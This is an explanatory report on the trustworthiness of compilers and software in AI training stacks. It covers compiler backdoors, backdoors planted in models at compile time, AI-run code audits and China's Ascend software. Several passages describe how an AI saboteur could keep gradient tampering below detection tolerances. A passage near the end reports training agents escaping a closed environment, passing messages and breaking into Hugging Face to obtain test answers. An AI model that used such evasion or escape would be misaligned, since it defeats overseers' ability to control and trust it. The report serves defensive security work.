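Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The first step of his attack was to modify a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login command, it inserted code that accepted a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the user's real one. The login command's source showed no sign of the backdoor, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the code that inserted it.

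Programmers usually write C compilers in C, so the installed compiler translates the source of the next one. Thompson used this to hide the change. He added a second piece of malicious code that made the compiler insert both pieces into any C compiler it compiled. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both pieces from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got a new compiler with both pieces, and so on for every later generation.

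Information can also survive this way for innocent reasons. Thompson's example was "\v", which C programmers write for the character with code 11. A programmer has to write the number 11 in the compiler's source once. After that, the source can define "\v" as "\v", because the installed compiler already contains the number.

According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's online notes on the lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally. Someone discovered it because a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. A more careful attacker would not have left that clue. An AI saboteur could use the same method to target the routine that combines gradients instead of the login command.

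Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves. No state could meet that standard for a training stack.

### XcodeGhost

Xcode is Apple's official tool for developing iPhone apps. In 2015 someone uploaded altered copies of its installer to a file-sharing service run by the Chinese company Baidu, and some Chinese developers used them. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the copies contained an extra file of malicious compiled code, which Xcode built into the developers' apps. At least two of these apps passed Apple's review. Malwarebytes' *XcodeGhost malware infiltrates App Store* (2015) first gave the number of infected apps as 39, then cited calculations of nearly 3,500. MacRumors' *What You Need to Know About iOS Malware XcodeGhost* (2015) reported that the malware collected details such as the device's name and language, and that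 some infected apps were on sale outside China.

The developers' source code was clean, as in Thompson's attack, but XcodeGhost did not reproduce itself. A developer could remove it by installing Apple's genuine Xcode and rebuilding the app. Developers would have prevented the infection by checking the installer against a hash from Apple. Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, was closer to Thompson's attack. It altered one of the Delphi compiler's libraries, so programs built on an infected machine spread the virus to other copies of Delphi.

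### Compiling the compiler twice

Henry Spencer, a programmer, proposed a test for Thompson's attack in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2009) worked out the test in detail in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* and used an automated theorem prover to prove that it works under stated assumptions.

Suppose a project has a compiler binary *A*, which supposedly came from the source code *s* by compiling itself. The project also has a different compiler, *T*, which it has reason to trust. Write C(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* makes from *s*. The project then computes

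*B*₁ = C(*s*, *T*), then *B*₂ = C(*s*, *B*₁),

and checks whether *B*₂ and *A* are identical, bit for bit.

*B*₁ will not match *A*, because *T* generates different machine instructions. But both came from the same source, so if *A* has no backdoor, they must give the same output for the same input. *B*₂ is therefore what a clean *A* would produce from its own source, which is another copy of *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden code, *B*₂ lacks it and the two files differ. To pass the test, an attacker would also have to corrupt *T* so that it recognised *s* and planted the same backdoor.

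The test depends on several assumptions. The compiler must be deterministic, meaning it produces the same binary every time from the same source and settings. The testers need the exact source and build settings, and if a different compiler originally produced *A*, they need that compiler's source as well. *T* must translate *s* correctly, including any non-standard language features that *s* uses. The machines that run the test and the program that compares the files must not be compromised either.

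*T* can be very slow, and it only has to compile one program. Wheeler even allows it to contain malware, as long as the malware does not affect the test. A project could therefore write its own *T*, or perhaps use a C compiler written by AI.

A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source to check that it is harmless. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption failed, though not necessarily because of an attack.

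### What Wheeler found with GCC

Wheeler first tried the test on small compilers, including a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The Lisp compiler's files differed, and the difference led directly to code that looked for a login program.

Wheeler then tested GCC, the standard compiler on Linux. The Linux distribution Fedora had not kept enough information for anyone to rebuild its copy of GCC exactly, so he built his own copy of version 3.0.4. He chose Intel's icc as the trusted compiler because it had seemed fairly reliable in early tests and supported many of GCC's extensions to C, which made it more likely to compile GCC correctly. It was also unlikely to hide the same backdoor, since a separate company had developed it and it probably shared little code with GCC. icc could not easily compile three newer versions of GCC that he tried.

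The first comparison failed. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build process reused part of a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler mixed code from two different compilers. GCC also recorded the name of the folder where he built it, so he had to use the same name both times. Once he corrected the build process, the files matched bit for bit.

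This shows the test works on a large industrial compiler, but it gives little information about the copies of GCC people were using in 2009, because Wheeler tested one he had made himself. He also left out the assembler, the linker and the operating system, which a project would need to include because any of them could hide similar code.

Reproducible builds, which have become much more common since then, remove most of the obstacles Wheeler met. But Intel has replaced icc with a compiler based on LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler parts. GCC and Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, are now the obvious pair to test against each other.

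### Building up from 357 bytes

Another approach, called *bootstrapping* from source, avoids relying on an existing compiler. Engineers start from a program small enough to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and repeat this until they have a modern compiler.

Among the better-known Linux distributions, GNU Guix has taken this furthest. It used to start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made programs, including GCC, which *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) called next to impossible to audit. Its developers cut this to about 120 megabytes, then 60. The project's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that every package was now ultimately built from a 357-byte program.

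| Stage | What it can do |
|---|---|
| hex0, the 357-byte seed | Turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1, hex2, M0 and other small tools | Handle labels and named machine instructions |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a simple form of C |
| Mes | Runs Scheme programs, including a fuller C compiler |
| TinyCC | Compiles enough C to build an old version of GCC |
| GCC 2.95.3, then GCC 4.9.4 | Compile the newer tools that the rest of the system needs |

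The chain from the seed to GCC 4.9.4 has at least 20 programs, counting helpers such as the unpacking tool gzip. It uses old versions because newer ones need more existing software to build. For example, building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013.

The seed's source is the same hexadecimal digits with comments added, so a reviewer can compare the two directly. The Scheme interpreter in Mes has about 5,000 lines, which would take 25 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. The old versions of GCC are far longer, and a backdoor in their source could pass to everything built afterwards.

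Guix's developers still relied on a 25-megabyte program that runs the first steps, and on an existing Linux kernel. A related project, live-bootstrap, can start without an existing kernel. Both projects still depend on the processor and its firmware being uncompromised, so a compromised management controller could alter the files as the machine builds them.

A project can use the two methods together. A version of GCC built up from the seed makes a good trusted compiler for Wheeler's test, because it does not descend from any of the suspect binaries.

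### The compilers in an AI project

AI software uses specialized compilers as well as ordinary ones. XLA compiles whole models, mainly for the JAX and TensorFlow frameworks. TorchInductor does the same for PyTorch, usually by generating code for Triton. NVIDIA's nvcc compiles programs in CUDA C++, the company's extension of C++ for its GPUs.

| Compiler | Source code | Independent second implementation |
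|---|---|---|
| LLVM, including Clang | Open | GCC, for C and C++ |
| Triton | Open | None; versions for other chips share much of its code |
| XLA | Open | IREE accepts much of the same input, but also uses LLVM |
| TorchInductor | Open | None, though PyTorch can run the same model without it |
| nvcc | Closed | Clang, which still needs ptxas |
| ptxas, NVIDIA's assembler | Closed | None that is complete; NAK was built for graphics |

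Triton, XLA and TorchInductor are less exposed to Thompson's attack than the table might suggest. They are C++ and Python programs that do not compile themselves, so they cannot pass a hidden backdoor to later versions of themselves. A project with a sound C++ compiler and Python interpreter can rebuild all three and remove anything that was not in the source. Checking GCC and Clang thoroughly therefore protects much of the software built with them.

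The project can also use the second half of Wheeler's test. Engineers could build Triton once with GCC and once with Clang. The two copies would be different files, but both should generate the same PTX, the intermediate code that ptxas reads, from the same input. The engineers would have to switch off *autotuning*, in which Triton times several versions of a GPU program and keeps the fastest. Small variations in speed can change which version Triton keeps, so the engineers would record one choice and use it for both copies.

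LLVM is a weak point in this plan because Triton, XLA and NVIDIA's nvcc all use it. Two copies of Triton built with different C++ compilers would still contain the same LLVM source code, and a backdoor there would affect both.

None of this works for ptxas without NVIDIA's source code. NVIDIA could run the test itself while government engineers watched, much as it could for its firmware.

### Backdoors added while a model is compiled

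In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, so that it added a small detector to any model it compiled. The model behaved normally unless the detector found a secret pattern in the input, in which case the model gave an answer the attacker had chosen.

The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests and did not reduce the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs. The pattern for text had about five million possible forms, and the chosen one did not occur in Wikipedia. The pattern for images had 2³⁰⁰ forms, so nobody could find it by trying inputs. Inspecting the training data, the model's design or its weights would not have revealed the backdoor, because it did not exist until the model was compiled. When the researchers translated the machine code of one compiled language model back into readable form, they found that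 the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. They judged that a reviewer would be unlikely to spot this without knowing the precise attack.

Clifford and colleagues attacked finished models, but they note that compiling the training code also creates opportunities for attack. They urge anyone with a safety-critical model to reject proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. A project that uses NVIDIA GPUs cannot follow that advice yet, because it needs NVIDIA's proprietary ptxas compiler.

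Three years later, *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack could use a compiler that nobody had tampered with. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to make it faster, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. In the ordinary models the researchers measured, this changed the final outputs by about a millionth at most, and the predictions stayed the same. They then designed models in which a secret trigger made this tiny change switch on part of the network, which amplified the change into a wrong answer.

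Before compilation, the trigger did nothing and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation with PyTorch's compiler, TVM or Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, the trigger worked in nearly 100% of cases, with a low of about 97%. On normal inputs, the compiled and uncompiled models gave the same prediction at least 99.9% of the time. The researchers could also target a single combination of compiler and hardware. One model's trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but no better than chance on five others.

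They also tested 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with, and in 31 of them found inputs for which compilation changed the prediction. They searched for inputs on which the model was almost undecided between two answers, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The deliberate attack is more dangerous, but the attacker has to supply the model. A national project trains its own main model, so the risk is mostly from the smaller models it downloads for jobs such as filtering data.

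### Why honest results differ

Computers store most non-whole numbers approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the resulting 2 gives 16,777,218.

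Different compilers group sums differently, and so do the versions an autotuner chooses from. Some GPU programs also let thousands of threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so even the same program on the same chip can give slightly different results. Training makes this harder to control because it combines gradients from many chips. PyTorch has settings that force many operations to be deterministic, but they often make those operations slower.

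Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that exact repetition is easier than many people assume, at least for running finished models. Two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, reproduced a run's output bit for bit when Cankaya had recorded the right information about the original run and the software avoided sums whose order depends on which thread finishes first. A software emulator could also reproduce the results of several NVIDIA GPUs without using those GPUs.

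Repeating a run exactly does not expose a backdoored compiler if both runs use the same compiled program. If the project uses a different compiler for the second run, the order of additions usually changes, so the output bits differ even when neither compiler has a backdoor. One solution is to fix the order in advance so that independent programs can follow it. The RepOps library in *Verde* (2025) does this to get identical results on different kinds of hardware. An emulator written separately from NVIDIA's software could also check the results, though probably only on small samples, because emulation is slow.

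Wheeler's test is secure only if the compilers it uses do not share too much code. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that rival states check an AI agreement by comparing outputs from at least three separately sourced computer systems. The same condition applies to those systems.

### Whether close enough is good enough

Where exact comparison is impossible, a project can accept results that differ by less than some tolerance. This check can give a useful warning, but it is a poor replacement for Wheeler's test because it covers only the inputs that someone tried, while comparing two compiler binaries covers everything the compiler might do. ImpNet would pass the check even with a tolerance of zero, because it leaves ordinary results unchanged.

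A project is more likely to catch a backdoor if it checks real training steps instead of separate test inputs. Engineers would save the inputs to randomly chosen steps and repeat those steps with a different compiler on separate machines. If a backdoor visibly alters a fraction *f* of all steps, repeating *k* random steps catches at least one altered step with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. For a backdoor that alters one step in a thousand, repeating 1,000 steps gives a 63% chance of catching it, and repeating 3,000 gives a 95% chance.

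A careful saboteur would keep every change within the tolerance. Ordinary rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel. If each error is about size *e*, they add up to roughly *e*√*n* after *n* steps, while deliberate errors of the same size, all in one direction, add up to *en*. Over a million steps, the deliberate errors have 1,000 times the effect of ordinary rounding, though no single step looks wrong. This estimate is rough, because later training may correct some of the damage or make it worse.

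Engineers could look for a consistent direction by averaging the differences over many repeated steps. With 10,000 repeats, ordinary rounding errors average out to about *e*/100, so a push of size *e* would stand out. Those errors could still hide a push of *e*/100, which over a million steps would have ten times the effect of ordinary rounding. The saboteur could also make the direction depend on the training data, so that simple averaging wouldn't reveal it.

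A project should therefore require its compilers and the code they generate to match bit for bit, and allow small differences only in results that it cannot reproduce exactly. Without NVIDIA's source code or a complete substitute for ptxas, the project has to use the weaker, tolerance-based check for the last step of compilation.

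## Project Glasswing and audits done by AI

Britain's inspection centre never had enough people to read Huawei's code. An AI model that reads code well would remove that shortage, and by 2026 such models existed. They found accidental flaws much faster than people could confirm and fix them. There is far less evidence that they can find a deliberately hidden backdoor.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

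On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic held the model back from the public because of its hacking ability. In tests, Anthropic had used it to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest, a 27-year-old flaw, let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

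Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June. NVIDIA's membership matters most to an AI project because NVIDIA can scan the source code of its closed libraries and firmware, but its customers would have to rely on NVIDIA's own account of the results.

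Anthropic itself also scanned more than 1,000 shared open-source projects by late May, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Six outside security firms check many of the findings before the software's developers receive a report, but Anthropic sends others unchecked. The table combines data from *Project Glasswing* with figures recorded in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and figures that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

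| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. This rate is somewhat flattering because it includes duplicates and real bugs that developers decline to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The model also overrates the severity of its findings. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when its detailed ledger listed only 202.

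Some of the published flaws are in software that an AI project would run. Two in the Linux kernel let an ordinary user take over the machine. One in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and Kubernetes, let a malicious container image write to the server's own disk. The published CVE records (entries for known flaws) list no flaws in PyTorch, Triton or LLVM. Anthropic doesn't name a project until the disclosure period ends, so those three may be among the unnamed projects.

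### A better model or a bigger budget

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It separated finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months.

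Mythos Preview's gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that developers had already scanned with several AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better, though Garrity's figures suggest that its rankings still need checking.

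Evidence from Firefox, however, suggests that a stronger model makes a difference. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one that was 15 years old and another in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had already tested extensively. A government planning an audit can buy both a strong model and a lot of computing time, so it doesn't much need to know which of them accounts for the results.

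### Sixty-three planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Linux or Firefox, so Glasswing cannot show what share of them an AI audit misses. DARPA, the American military's research agency, measured that share by planting flaws in real open-source programs. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched the programs for about six days without human help.

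Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year earlier they had found 37% and patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task, such as proving that a flaw existed or patching it, cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

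In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this success came from language models. They reran the search using only *fuzzing*, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. The competing systems found another 22, mostly in challenges where they had to examine a recent change instead of a whole program. This is encouraging for a project that aims to check every update.

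The test was easier than a real audit in some ways, because most of the planted flaws resembled known ones and the scored programs came with test software that the systems could use to run them. Large programs still caused trouble. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably stalled two of the three top-scoring systems. PyTorch and its GPU code could be at least as hard to build and run.

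### The price of scanning a training stack

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on 54 million lines of code, or about two-thirds of a cent per line. That count includes repeats, since Wireshark's 4.9 million lines appeared in seven challenges. The 24 scored projects contain fewer than 10 million distinct lines, which puts the cost nearer 4 cents per distinct line. The table applies both rates to the earlier estimates of an AI project's open-source code.

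| Job | Lines | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code a training server might use, once | 15 million | $100,000 | $560,000 |
| The wider stack, once | 50 million | $330,000 | $1.9 million |
| A year's changes to the wider stack | 7.5 million | $50,000 | $280,000 |

Human reviewers would need about 167 person-years to read the 50 million lines, which would cost $67 million at the hypothetical salary of $400,000. The AI scan costs less than 3% of that. A project could repeat the scan ten times for under $20 million to catch flaws the model missed earlier.

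The last row is probably too low, because a model has to read the surrounding code to understand a change. Pricing each change as a separate run gives a more cautious figure. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times on OpenBSD for under $20,000, or about $20 a run. Linux, LLVM and PyTorch together take in about 120,000 changes a year, so one such run per change would cost about $2.4 million a year.

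Google scans changes to its Chrome browser every day. In May 2026 the scans stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). A state could easily afford to scan its training stack in the same way, except for the closed-source code.

### From a report to a running fix

Money does much less to speed up the later steps. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week to developers and recorded 23 fixes a week. At that rate, developers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because Anthropic probably misses some fixes that developers don't announce.

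The first delay is in confirming the findings, which Anthropic calls the limiting step. By November the outside firms had reported only 1,862 of their 6,009 confirmed findings to developers. Developers also have to deal with reports from everyone else. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer quoted in Willison (2026), said the Linux security team used to get two or three reports a week and was now getting five to ten a day. Most were correct, but several people often reported the same bug. In May Linus Torvalds called the team's mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Some maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

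AI can write the fixes, but many contain errors that tests miss. Zhang and colleagues gave two general coding agents the planted flaws and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. The rejection rate was 16–21% for the more accurate competition systems.

Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. One patch for an image library made the program safe but gave pixels at the edges of pictures the wrong colours. A similar mistake in a matrix library could corrupt a model unnoticed, which is what a saboteur would want. These agents used models from 2025, and newer ones should do better. But *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026) reports that in an experiment the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman described in March 2026, an AI produced 60 possible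 bugs with fixes, and about a third were wrong.

The time from discovery to repair varies enormously. The last three rows here come from Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| AI system writes a patch in DARPA's final | 45 minutes on average |
| Google confirms, fixes, tests and releases a Chrome repair | 1 to 2 days |
| Open-source developers patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found | 2 weeks on average |
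| Organisations repair a critical flaw in a web application | 35 days (median) |
| Organisations repair a flaw of any kind | 252 days on average |
| Attackers start to exploit a flaw | About 5 days on average |

The two-week average dates from May and probably covers only the flaws that developers had already fixed. It leaves out the thousands still waiting.

Google can fix Chrome quickly because it controls the code, the tests and the release. AI agents now propose fixes for most of Chrome's flaws, and people review the fixes. Two recent Chrome releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. A national project could do the same with its own copies of Linux and PyTorch, without waiting for upstream developers, but it would have to maintain those private fixes and interrupt training to install some of them. Firmware fixes would still take weeks to test and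 install.

### Why the public counts have hardly moved

By August 2026, Nanos and colleagues had seen no clear change in the public counts of flaws in core AI software, which should be rising if AI finds so many. They did find a statistically significant surge among Glasswing's members compared with other organisations, though members also have a publicity motive for announcing many fixes.

Nanos and colleagues' suggestion that publication lags behind discovery fits Anthropic's figures. Its 5,087 reports had led to only 230 CVE records by November, so anyone counting CVEs would miss more than 95% of them. Linux may be a case where the rise came late. Nanos and colleagues found no significant increase there either, but in September Kroah-Hartman showed a chart on which the number of CVEs fixed per release had gone from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching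 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). The kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security, so this count is a better measure of how many fixes are made than of how dangerous the flaws are.

The flat counts are therefore poor evidence that PyTorch and CUDA have few flaws remaining. But the lag doesn't prove that AI has found many in them, since people may have searched browsers and operating systems harder. A national project would learn more by scanning its own copies than by waiting for the statistics.

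### Looking for a deliberate backdoor

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidental flaws. AI systems usually confirm a suspected flaw by making the program crash or by building a working attack, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises so few false alarms. Neither method works on code that rounds gradients slightly wrong, so even if a model flagged the odd arithmetic, a person would still have to decide whether it was sabotage, a mistake or a deliberate shortcut.

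DARPA's planted flaws included four backdoors. Three contained the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests that made them easy to recognise. The competing systems found at least two of these. One was behind a mathematical condition that random inputs would almost never meet, so AI can sometimes work out a hidden trigger. The fourth, in a Java library, was obfuscated, and no system patched it. It crashed the whole Java environment and left little indication of where the fault was. Four backdoors are too few to estimate a detection rate, and all of them broke a program in a way that the organisers could test.

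For closed software such as CUDA, the model would have to work from machine code. In February 2026 the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a test in which AI agents had reverse-engineering tools but no source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half of the hidden backdoors, and most models also flagged clean programs as backdoored. Stronger models have come out since, but NVIDIA's libraries are much larger than the programs in the test.

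False alarms matter more for backdoors because backdoors are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stack has a million functions, one of them sabotaged, and a model wrongly flags one clean function in 1,000. Reviewers would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms, and the model might still have missed the sabotaged function. At three hours each, the false alarms would take about two person-years. A project could manage that once, but repeating it for every release would be harder.

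A saboteur can test code against public AI models, as with any other scanning tool, to see whether they detect the sabotage. The saboteur cannot do this with a stronger, unreleased model, so a state with access to one has an advantage.

### The same models in an attacker's hands

An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a stack has 100 useful flaws and an audit finds 86% of them, the share found in DARPA's final, 14 remain. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding each of those has a 77% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the attacker's searches are independent of the defender's. The duplicate reports about Linux suggest that similar models tend to find the same bugs. A defender who scans and repairs first would therefore do better than this against an attacker using the same model, but worse against one with a better model.

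Attackers have also become faster. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three part-time researchers built a working chain of browser attacks in weeks. Calif says this used to take leading specialist firms six months to a year of nearly full-time work. The researcher who found the bugs had almost no experience with browsers. Openly available models are improving at security tasks too, and users can remove any safeguards from them.

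The attacker may even be a model that the project is training. Nanos and colleagues recount how OpenAI's agents, during training in May 2026, broke through Artifactory, a commercial package mirror, and reached the internet from their closed environment. OpenAI had installed the mirror so that the agents could get software packages without an internet connection. It found and repaired the breach on 4 July, but four days later the agents were using the mirror to exchange messages again. From 9 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to a hacking test.

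## China's replacement of NVIDIA's software

China has gone further than any other country in replacing NVIDIA's chips and the software that runs on them. The main substitute is Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, which has its own driver, libraries and compiler. Huawei has trained very large models on Ascend since 2021, but China's leading AI labs have mostly used NVIDIA's chips. DeepSeek, the best known of them, reportedly plans to pre-train a model on Ascend in 2027, eight years after Huawei launched its first training chip.

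### Orders at home and export controls abroad

In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had ordered government offices and public institutions to replace foreign computers and software within three years. State-owned companies later received a similar order, known as Document 79. According to The Wall Street Journal, the order required them to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and report their progress every quarter.

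These orders mainly concerned office and business software, such as Windows and Oracle's databases. For AI, Beijing relied more on encouragement. It urged companies to choose Chinese frameworks such as Huawei's MindSpore over American ones, tech360.tv reports. Software that counts as domestic can still contain a lot of foreign code. For example, Kylin, an operating system the government has approved for official use, is a version of Linux.

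American export controls left Chinese companies with less choice. The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, and in 2020 it cut the company off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of its Ascend chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of NVIDIA's most powerful chips to China.

Beijing then began to discourage purchases of the NVIDIA chips that were still legal. It questioned NVIDIA about backdoors, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that it had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had already installed. Compliance seems to have been patchy, since Reuters later found that state-owned groups had bought restricted NVIDIA chips.

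### Huawei's stack, layer by layer

Huawei launched the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the more powerful Ascend 910, its first chip for training, in 2019, according to a speech by its then chairman, Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. CANN's *operators* are ready-made routines for jobs such as multiplying matrices.

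| Layer | On an NVIDIA server | On an Ascend server | Source code of the Ascend version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | GSP firmware | Ascend firmware | Closed |
| Driver | Kernel module and user-mode driver | Ascend driver | Partly open since December 2025 |
| Libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | CANN's operators and HCCL | Open since late 2025 |
| Final compiler | ptxas | BiSheng | Closed as of April 2026 |
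| Kernel language | CUDA C++, Triton | Ascend C, Triton-Ascend | Open |
| Framework | PyTorch | MindSpore, or PyTorch with an extension | Open; MindSpore since 2020 |

*HIVM* (Tarasov, Trachino et al., 2026), a tutorial by Huawei engineers, follows a program down this stack. Huawei's PyTorch extension passes the model to Triton-Ascend, a version of the Triton compiler for Huawei's chips. Another compiler, AscendNPU-IR, rearranges the result to suit the chip's memory and processing units. BiSheng then turns it into machine code, the same job that ptxas does for NVIDIA. In April 2026 Huawei still supplied BiSheng only as a binary. The compiler code that Huawei presented as newly open in August consisted of AscendNPU-IR and Triton-Ascend, according to *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (Open Source For You, 2026).

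Huawei also tried to replace PyTorch with its own framework, MindSpore. TechInsights reports that Huawei released MindSpore as open source in March 2020, hoping to build a new ecosystem around it, but also supported PyTorch and TensorFlow so that customers could bring their existing models. MindSpore is still used less than the American frameworks, according to tech360.tv.

Most developers would rather keep their PyTorch code, and Huawei's extension lets them. PyTorch allows a chip maker to register a new type of device and supply its own version of each operation. A simple program may need little more than a different device name, but custom GPU kernels need rewriting. By May 2026 Huawei had matched more than 2,300 PyTorch functions, according to *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座* (Zhang, 2026), a report on its developer conference. Supporting PyTorch was a practical decision, but it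 means Ascend has replaced much less of the framework layer than of the layers below.

### How open CANN is

In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code by the end of the year, except for the compiler and the virtual instruction set. For those it promised only open interfaces, which let other programs use these parts without showing how they work.

Huawei released its driver's source code in December 2025 (*driver*, 2025). Huawei's *CANN Version Mapping* calls CANN 8.5.0 the first open-source version. A second test version of CANN 9.0.0 followed on 31 March 2026 (Huawei, *CHANGELOG*, 2026), and by May Huawei had opened more than 50 code repositories and 800 operators. A reviewer can therefore read Huawei's matrix routines, but not those in NVIDIA's cuBLAS, which is closed-source.

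Rebuilding the software is harder than reading it. Huawei's *Quick Start* tells anyone compiling the driver to stay connected to the internet, because the build downloads precompiled binary libraries. The build is therefore not hermetic, and a reviewer can't see everything in the driver by reading the published source. The firmware comes as a separate package.

Huawei recommends Linux 5.4, 5.10 or 6.8 for the driver. The kernel's developers stopped maintaining 6.8 in 2024 and 5.4 in December 2025, so anyone using either depends on a Linux distributor for security fixes.

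CANN is also not open source in the usual sense. Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* lets people modify and distribute the code, but only for systems with Huawei's AI processors. The licence is revocable, and Huawei can end it if a user sues over intellectual property in the software. Other Chinese chip makers, such as Cambricon, cannot adapt the code for their own chips, so China is paying for several separate software stacks.

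### Which models Ascend has trained

Claims that a model "runs on Huawei" often refer only to *inference*, which means running a finished model and is much easier than training one. Training starts with *pre-training*, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of data. This stage usually takes most of the computing power. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions and do particular tasks.

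| Model | Date | Parameters | Work done on Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, from Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory | April 2021 | 200 billion | All training |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, from Huawei | May 2025 | 718 billion | All training |
| TeleChat3, from China Telecom and Huawei | December 2025 | 105 billion to over a trillion | All training |
| GLM-Image, from Z.ai | January 2026 | 16 billion | All training, according to Z.ai |
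| GLM-5, from Z.ai | February 2026 | 744 billion | All training, according to Reuters |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Post-training by a team that included Huawei |
| DeepSeek V5 | Planned for 2027 | Unknown | Pre-training, according to industry sources |

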